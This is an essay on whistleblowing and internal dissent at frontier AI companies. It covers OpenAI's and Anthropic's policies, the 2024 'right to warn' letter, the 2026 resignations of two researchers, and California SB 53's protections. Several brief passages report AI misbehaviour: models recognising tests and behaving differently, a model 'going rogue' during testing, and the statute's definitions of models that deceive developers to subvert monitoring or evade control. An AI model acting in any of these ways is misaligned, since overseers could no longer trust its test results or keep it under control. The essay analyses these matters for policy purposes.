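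The index's survey asked whether each company had a whistleblowing policy and function covering its frontier AI staff, and whether anyone could read the policy without logging in. In the November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI's policy as public and xAI's and Anthropic's as private, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. These questions measure openness, which makes a policy easier to judge, but a company could publish an excellent policy on fraud and harassment that gave employees no way to raise a technical disagreement.

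AIWI assessed OpenAI's original three-page whistleblowing policy from 2024 against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. With help from lawyers and academics, it made 13 recommendations, 5 of which it considered critical. OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version in January 2026, though it said that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the critical ones. It called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, and particularly liked the separate category for safety concerns, the larger role for Compliance and the deadlines for keeping people informed.

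AIWI still found no appeals process and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagreed with the outcome. It could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, human resources and executives, or whether the experts Compliance consults would come from inside the company. The policy also lacked some commitments SB 53 requires for anonymous reports, such as monthly updates.

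AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies, and its assessment was preliminary. It covered only the written policy, and OpenAI may do more in practice. AIWI's criteria also come mostly from systems designed for reporting wrongdoing. A fraud investigation mainly needs an investigator with no connection to the accused. A dispute about a capability threshold also needs someone who understands the tests, and an independent compliance officer may not know enough virology to judge the results.

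### Whether the company should settle it

The companies' case for settling technical disputes internally rests largely on that need for expertise. OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed in the course of research and product launches, because evaluating them is "a high context endeavor". An outsider would need to learn what the model can do, how staff tested it and which safeguards they plan to use. METR's staff already knew the field, yet they needed about eleven weeks and unusual access to assess the pace of Anthropic's research. A colleague could rerun a disputed test much sooner, and no one would have to send dangerous biological details or trade secrets outside the company.

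OpenAI also asks employees to accept that some decisions will go against them. It says disagreement alone does not mean anything has gone wrong if the people responsible acted in good faith, reasoned well and debated the question properly. This is fair up to a point. A company where any dissenter could stop a release would probably never release anything, and colleagues might argue less freely if every argument could become a formal case.

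Critics object that the people who make a decision also handle complaints about it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. At OpenAI, Compliance may refer a concern to the same leaders who made the final decision. Even if these people are honest, they may find it hard to see why they were wrong, especially when a release is under way. AIWI also cites the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies.

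AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not by itself show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because internal reporters would make up most of the cases anyway if nearly everyone tries an internal channel first.

The critics have the better argument about who should answer a dissenting employee. The need for context is a good reason to choose a reviewer who knows the subject, but it doesn't mean the reviewer should be the person who made the decision. A company could require a different group of its own experts to review the evidence and reply in writing, and let the employee take the matter to the board if she still disagreed. Nuclear regulators and space agencies have formal procedures for dissent, and an AI company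 could adopt something similar without revealing any secrets. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised such a process in its published policies.

If the answer is still no, both companies give an employee some freedom to take the concern further. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can report to an outside authority at any time without informing the company, and it names the California attorney general's hotline. But the same policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so an employee who takes her concern to a journalist may be investigated.

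## Warning the public: the 2024 "right to warn" letter and what followed

An employee who can't get her concerns addressed inside her company may decide to tell the public. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who did so risked losing a large amount of money, even if she revealed no secrets.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

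The non-disparagement terms went much further than ordinary confidentiality, which protects information. They barred a former employee from saying that she thought OpenAI was careless, even if she relied entirely on public facts, which a promise to keep secrets would have allowed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its AI approached human ability. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to explain why he left.

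OpenAI retreated soon after Piper's article. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Altman may not have read what he signed, but the company was threatening to take back equity, whether or not it ever did so.

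OpenAI later told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. It said it had informed staff in May and followed up in July, according to an August letter to Altman on the U.S. Senate website (2024).

The agreement did not frighten everyone who signed it. In the online discussion *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalled assuming that OpenAI couldn't mean the clause literally, and said that lawyers now thought the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Even an unenforceable clause, however, can keep people silent if they cannot afford to challenge it in court.

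### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, urging the agency to enforce its rules. They had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's contracts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

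One of those rules bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that OpenAI made staff waive the rewards Congress offers to successful whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts. They cited the precedent of KBR, an engineering company the SEC had punished in 2015 although it had agreed to correct its wording.

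Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman in August that the agreements might be stopping staff from making protected disclosures to regulators. The other August letter asked more practical questions about the anonymous "Integrity Line", which OpenAI said it had opened in March 2024 and which accepted concerns about AI safety. The letter asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. These questions are useful for any internal channel, because staff may not trust even a well-designed one.

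The complaint could help free OpenAI's staff to talk to the government, but it was about securities law. A company that misjudges whether its model can help build a weapon has not necessarily misled its investors. An employee who disagreed with the company's judgment and went to the SEC would need to connect that disagreement to something the company had told investors.

### The letter and its four principles

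Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made a much broader demand on June 4, 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

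The signatories called on companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
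3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise such concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four principles apply to "risk-related" concerns or information, and none requires the employee to allege that anyone broke a law or a company policy, so an employee who thinks that a model has crossed a threshold would qualify. The independent organisation in the second principle would suit her because it could understand the tests without answering to the people who decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives her a right to a review by such an organisation.

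OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, which board members and OpenAI's own safety leaders ran at the time. The hotline and committee met part of the second principle, but the committee was not independent.

Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories offered few details. He found only one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton acknowledged that the staff's agreements with OpenAI might explain why they said so little, but he thought people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions.

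Newton could not have known that the Bing allegation would later be confirmed. The August letter on the U.S. Senate website says that Microsoft reversed its denial, and that the company had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. The allegation was easy to confirm because that only required finding out whether the board had approved the test, not judging how dangerous GPT-4 was.

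### How well the argument has aged

The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders do not. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account. But ordinary whistleblower law focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet covered by any law. Confidentiality agreements also stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

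The companies had already conceded that the risks were serious. The notes to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quote OpenAI's promise to operate "as if these risks are existential".

Companies publish far more about their models now than they did in 2024, but outsiders still lack a lot of important information, especially about unreleased models. Outside evaluators, as well as employees, can be a source of it, as METR's access to Anthropic showed.

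The claim about weak duties needs updating, because SB 53 now requires companies to publish information that the public can compare with their behaviour. But the companies' financial incentives have probably grown stronger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while competing closely with each other.

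Companies do not always follow those incentives. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around the start of October OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour. But the signatories claimed only that the public could not rely on all the companies to share information voluntarily, which is compatible with one good decision at one company.

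The letter's description of whistleblower law is its most dated part, at least in California. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has done nothing illegal. It also gives safety frameworks legal force, so more of the risks now fall under some regulation. But it gives staff no general right to take their concerns to the press.

Confidentiality is still a serious obstacle, though a smaller one. OpenAI has dropped agreements that banned criticism for life, Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to suppress safety concerns, and SB 53 bans contracts that prevent protected disclosures. Former staff can now say much more freely what they think of a company, but they often cannot share the evidence behind their views, which matters a great deal in a dispute over a threshold. An employee who had read Anthropic's private estimate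 could have said in August that she was worried about the pace of AI research, but the public would have learned far more from the estimate itself.

The argument also assumes that the public could do something useful with what insiders disclose. That is plausible if a company has hidden a bad test result. But if experts disagree about what a result means, most readers cannot tell who is right and may believe whichever side they already trusted.

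### Publishing secrets as a last resort

The fourth principle is the most controversial, because it would let an employee publish confidential material and keep her job. The third principle requires staff to protect trade secrets, but the fourth requires them only to avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", which suggests that they could reveal a trade secret if they couldn't give the warning without it.

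A company could reasonably object that this would help its competitors, which is how Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's study. But an employee can often publish a conclusion without the method behind it. If someone had revealed only Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up, competitors would have learned little they could use.

The letter makes no explicit exception for details that are dangerous for anyone to have. The biologist who disagreed with her manager could tell the public that graders had struggled to distinguish the generalists' plans from the specialists'. She would not need to publish the plans, but sceptics might demand more detail, and she might be tempted to supply it. The signatories could have ruled out publishing anything that would help someone make a weapon, and this would barely have weakened their principle.

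An employee may also be wrong. The letter sets no standard for how good her reasons must be, so a company that adopted the principle might have to tolerate an alarming disclosure based on a misread test. The signatories' main safeguard is to accept that staff should raise concerns internally first, once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Experts could then catch many mistakes before the public heard about them. Until such a process exists, the signatories want staff to remain free to go public, which gives companies a good reason to build one.

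It is much less clear when that process has "failed". It has clearly failed if the board ignores an employee's concern. But the board and an independent expert might examine her evidence carefully and conclude that she is mistaken. The letter asks her to use the process only "initially", which suggests that she could still go public. On that reading, anyone who lost a technical argument could publish confidential evidence and claim protection. A company would be more likely to accept a narrower rule, under which the process fails if nobody independent examines the evidence or if the company refuses to act on the findings. That rule would sometimes silence a dissenter who was right when the experts were wrong, but only after she had received a proper hearing.

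OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle in either form, since its policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. It dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes a response from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July 2026. He said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought it essential to know what kind of information could justify the dismissals. He seems right to ask, because a rule that treats a safety conclusion as being as secret as a training method protects the company from embarrassment as well as from competitors.

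### "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2024 letter had 13 signatories, nearly half of them anonymous. Two years later, far more staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on July 28, and the total soon reached 1,171.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (Schulman, Pachocki, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Companies and countries might need more time, but competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went slightly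 further than the statement, which asks for the means to slow down but does not say when to use them.

Little of this was dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, so a junior employee took little risk by adding her name. The statement also did not dispute any company's determination. It reported the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, but a signatory could still have agreed with Anthropic's August determination that progress had not yet doubled.

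Some personal comments on the statement were more pointed. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned models, feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks. That might be a reason to distrust hurried determinations in general, but Carroll did not identify any that OpenAI had got wrong.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

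He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Since he was not alleging that Anthropic had broken its rules, a compliance investigator would have had nothing to investigate, and there was no determination for a reviewer to reconsider.

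Coxon did mention a problem that affects every determination: he said models now recognize when they are being tested and reason about it. If a model behaves differently because of this, its test results may be a poor guide to what it will do later. Coxon gave this as a reason for general alarm, but a colleague could use it to argue that a particular test had underestimated a particular model, which a company could investigate.

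Coxon's case does not fit well with Newton's 2024 suggestion that OpenAI's agreements might explain why staff said so little about specific decisions. Coxon felt free to attack two former employers by name, yet he objected to the industry's course as a whole, apparently because that was what worried him. He had also left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its models, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

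Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but kept building more powerful models. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. This is roughly right, though they may have judged the size of the danger differently. They mainly disagreed over whether a company that sees the danger should stay in the race, which no capability test could settle.

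Coxon's posts had an immediate effect in Congress. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their ideas ranged from a special committee on AI to a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) noted that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff and included lawmakers who rarely spoke forcefully about AI.

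But this was mostly attention, and Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four more days in session before the November election. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, but Thune had already been working on it for some time by July. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. An employee with a narrower complaint, such as that a company had misjudged a threshold, might persuade that lawmaker more easily but would be unlikely to reach 169 million people.

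Coxon also agreed to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, and the council expected Kokotajlo to appear too. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon had not reported a violation, so he would not have qualified for such a reward.

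### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current version of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to 凤凰网. He therefore knew the company's determinations far better than most critics do.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices,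 but were rushing from one launch to the next and could not take enough care.

He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

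Altman has long defended iterative deployment by arguing that people find flaws early when they can use the technology. This argument is good when failures are small and correctable, but much weaker for a model that has crossed a threshold for catastrophic harm, because its first failure could be catastrophic. Developers set thresholds partly to identify models for which they can no longer learn by trial and error.

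Some readers asked how much OpenAI stock Robinson owned and had sold, and suspected that he had developed moral concerns only after he became rich. Those figures would be useful to know, but they would not show whether OpenAI takes enough care.

His complaint was more specific than Coxon's because he described how the company worked and pointed to an actual failure. But the coverage of his essay does not report that he disputed any of the 12 launches he had worked on or said that OpenAI had misjudged a threshold. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but he thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He would therefore still think the company was being careless even if an investigator found that it had followed the framework at every launch.

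## What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects people who work for a developer when they report a danger or a breach of the law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. Coxon and Robinson instead took their warnings to the public after leaving their companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). Section 1107 defines the terms, section 1107.1 sets out the rights and duties, and section 1107.2 addresses lost share value. The provisions bind every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company's revenue matters only for the anonymous internal channel, which large developers alone must provide.

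### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

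- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

An employee who foresees 50 serious injuries therefore falls one short of the threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that such a threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the likely harm from a new AI risk so exactly. The single-incident rule makes the calculation even harder. If a model helped a dozen poisoners kill ten people each, 120 people would die, but no single incident would meet the threshold.

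The kind of incident matters as much as its size. A model's attack on a power grid fits the definition if the model acts on its own, but probably not if criminals direct it, because humans are then overseeing the model. An employee who mainly fears that her company's model will make human hackers more dangerous may therefore have nothing to report under this definition, however many people those hackers could hurt.

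The definition also excludes three sources of risk: information that anybody could find in a substantially similar form without using an AI model, harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the third exclusion because lawful government activity can still be deadly, as the atomic tests in Nevada were.

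Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in share value does not count as lost property. If a cyberattack did $100 million of damage to a bank and its shares then lost $2 billion in value, the property loss counted would still be $100 million.

The definition covers foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size, so a risk from a developer's smaller models can also count as catastrophic. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, pointing this out at a hearing in September 2025. But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so section 1107.1 does not protect staff at a start-up that has never approached 10^26 operations.

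### Who is a covered employee

Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
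- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Labor Code uses the list of incidents only to define whose job qualifies for protection. A covered employee can report a danger before anything has happened. But most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, which has led to a misunderstanding. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, reported that employees generally have protection only once someone has been hurt, or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law covered reports made before or after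 harm occurs, he said he thought it covered both, and the text supports him.

A biologist who tests whether models can help make weapons clearly qualifies for protection under SB 53, because her job is to assess the risk of a catastrophe. It is less clear whether employees in other jobs qualify.

A security engineer who guards model weights has a strong claim to protection, because a theft of weights counts in deciding who qualifies even if it causes only property loss. Under SB 53's incident-reporting rules, such a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. LawAI points out that, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security helps to address this risk, so a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only those of its members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains the payroll system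 would qualify only on a very broad reading.

Whether SB 53 protects a product manager depends on her duties. If she decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a launch, she can argue that she manages the risk. If she only chooses features and prices, she probably can't. In that case, even if she sits in the meeting where the biologist presents an alarming result, only the biologist could safely report it as a danger.

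A contractor who tests models does not qualify, even if his work closely resembles the biologist's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final text, acknowledges that the law leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The law also leaves out an outside evaluator's own staff. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that he is an employee, but he would have to risk reporting his concerns before he knew whether he was protected.

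SB 53 does not mention former employees. An employee who loses her job for reporting a danger has the ordinary claim for retaliation. Her position is weaker if she resigns before reporting, because the statute protects "a covered employee" and she is no longer one. She might still argue that the company cannot use a contract she signed as an employee to stop her from going to the Attorney General.

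LawAI notes that the Labor Code governs only employment under California law, so a tester in a company's London office may not be protected. The code also does not protect an employee's relatives, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading of "covered employee". LawAI also expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify. But an employee has to decide whether to speak up without knowing how a court would rule in her case.

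### The danger ground and the violation ground

A covered employee can rely on either of two grounds. The danger ground applies if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". It applies even if nobody has broken a law. The violation ground applies if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part of SB 53 that deals with safety frameworks and public reports.

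The danger ground covers fewer risks than a covered employee may be responsible for managing. Her job may include preventing a loss of control that injures one person, since that would be a critical safety incident. But if she warns that such an accident is likely, and no more than 50 people are at risk, the danger ground does not protect her. LawAI criticises this gap because early warnings about smaller incidents could help prevent them.

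The violation ground covers a wide range of conduct. A large developer breaks the act if it departs from its safety framework, releases a new frontier model without a risk summary, or materially changes the framework without publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

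An employee who reasonably believes that her company has failed to report an incident can report that failure, and in doing so she will usually describe the incident too. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when an incident has been reported. Otherwise a conscientious employee may report it again.

Employees who do not qualify as covered can also report violations under an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, section 1102.5 now protects anyone on their staff who reports a failure to do so. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who aren't covered.

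The product manager could therefore tell the Attorney General that her company had skipped a test its framework requires. She could not rely on either section to report that the company had run every test but was about to release a dangerous model, unless something about the release also broke the law. Neither ground mentions a mistaken determination, so even the biologist would have to show that her disagreement amounts to a danger or a violation.

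### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 covers reports to more recipients, but only reports about violations of the law.

| Recipient | Covered employee reporting a danger | Any employee reporting a violation of law |
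|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| Federal authority | Yes | Yes, if it is a government or law enforcement agency |
| Another state agency, such as the Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes |
| Public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | Only if it is a federal authority | Yes |
| Person with authority over the employee | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Only if the colleague is also a covered employee | Yes |
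| Journalists, the public or outside evaluators | No | No |

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. It almost certainly means California's, because the statute also lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that the state's Attorney General runs. Reporting to the US Attorney General by mistake would do little harm, because SB 53 also protects disclosures to federal authorities.

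The statute does not define "federal authority," and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. A covered employee who wanted to brief a senator about a dangerous model would be wise to take the information to a federal agency or the Attorney General first.

The danger ground does not cover disclosures to the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd. Companies send the office their incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so its staff may know more about a model than anyone else in state government. A member of the public can report an incident to the office, but section 1107.1 does not protect a covered employee who warns it of a danger.

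The list also leaves a gap for reports made inside the company. A compliance officer may have full authority to investigate a complaint without being responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. If he isn't a covered employee and has no authority over the biologist, the list does not clearly cover a report she makes to him about a danger. She could avoid the problem by also reporting the danger to her manager.

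Neither law protects someone who goes to the press, and LawAI notes that SB 53 makes no exception even for imminent danger. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had called for protecting public warnings and reports to an independent expert body, but California did neither. METR's staff could understand the biologist's argument that her company had misread the crop disease exercise, but she would have more legal protection if she called the state hotline.

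The Attorney General may share a covered employee's report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity or national security. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, because SB 53 exempts it from California's Public Records Act.

When someone calls the Attorney General's hotline, officials must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. LawAI's criticism that people who report to the Attorney General are promised neither anonymity nor confidentiality is therefore slightly too harsh for hotline callers. However, the analysis describes no such duty after that review, and a company may be able to guess who called if only a few people knew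 about the problem.

### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

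This guarantees more than some companies had promised on their own. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January 2026 policy lacked the monthly updates. The quarterly rule is probably the most valuable part for a dissenter. It covers every report made through the channel, including any the company has dismissed, so her objection should reach the board even if everyone below it thinks she is wrong.

However, the duty is mostly to keep people informed. A company can comply by writing each month that it is still investigating. The statute sets no deadline for a decision, gives the employee no right to an explanation or an appeal, and doesn't specify what makes a process reasonable. LawAI worries that a company could give the job to its own lawyers or to an executive whose conduct might be the subject of a report.

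Anonymous reporters may also be easy to identify. If three biologists worked on an exercise and one of them anonymously disputes its conclusion, her manager can quickly work out who wrote the report. Guessing is easier when only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company to try to identify the reporter. Opening the channel to all staff would help hide her identity, but the law does not require it.

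Anonymity matters all the more because the law sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. Section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which requires a sensible basis for the belief as well as honesty.

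LawAI observes that an employee could use the reporting channel exactly as the law allows and still have no statutory protection. Suppose an engineer misreads a log entry, making a mistake any colleague could have pointed out, and sincerely reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server. He is entitled to use the channel because he believes what he wrote. But if his manager identifies him and dismisses him for the report, he may have no claim under section 1107.1, because a court could find that he had no reasonable cause for his belief.

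It makes some sense to have one standard for reporting and a stricter one for protection. Reading a poorly founded report takes a company little effort, and it should want to read them, since some worries that begin with thin evidence turn out to be right. Protecting the employee from dismissal is a greater burden. But an employee who reads that she may report anything in good faith could easily assume that she will be protected if she does. The law would have been better if it protected everyone who uses the channel honestly, at least from punishment for the report itself.

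Reasonable cause is a fairly lenient standard. LawAI describes it as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law, and it allows for honest mistakes. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported an early draft, overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a risk would cause. The employee needs only a reasonable belief. But that belief must cover everything in the definition, including the number of victims and the kind of incident, so a demanding definition makes even a lenient standard harder to meet.

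### Contracts, notices and remedies

A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under section 1107.1. Because the ban covers enforcement, a developer cannot use an agreement signed years ago to block such a report today. A developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a violation under section 1102.5.

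A company would break the law if it used an exit agreement like OpenAI's former one to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement agreements as such, so it would not stop a company from asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it in a newspaper. The San Francisco Public Press points out that the law does not mention taking back equity, the threat that made OpenAI's agreement so effective. Even so, taking away a covered employee's shares because she had made a protected report would look like plain retaliation.

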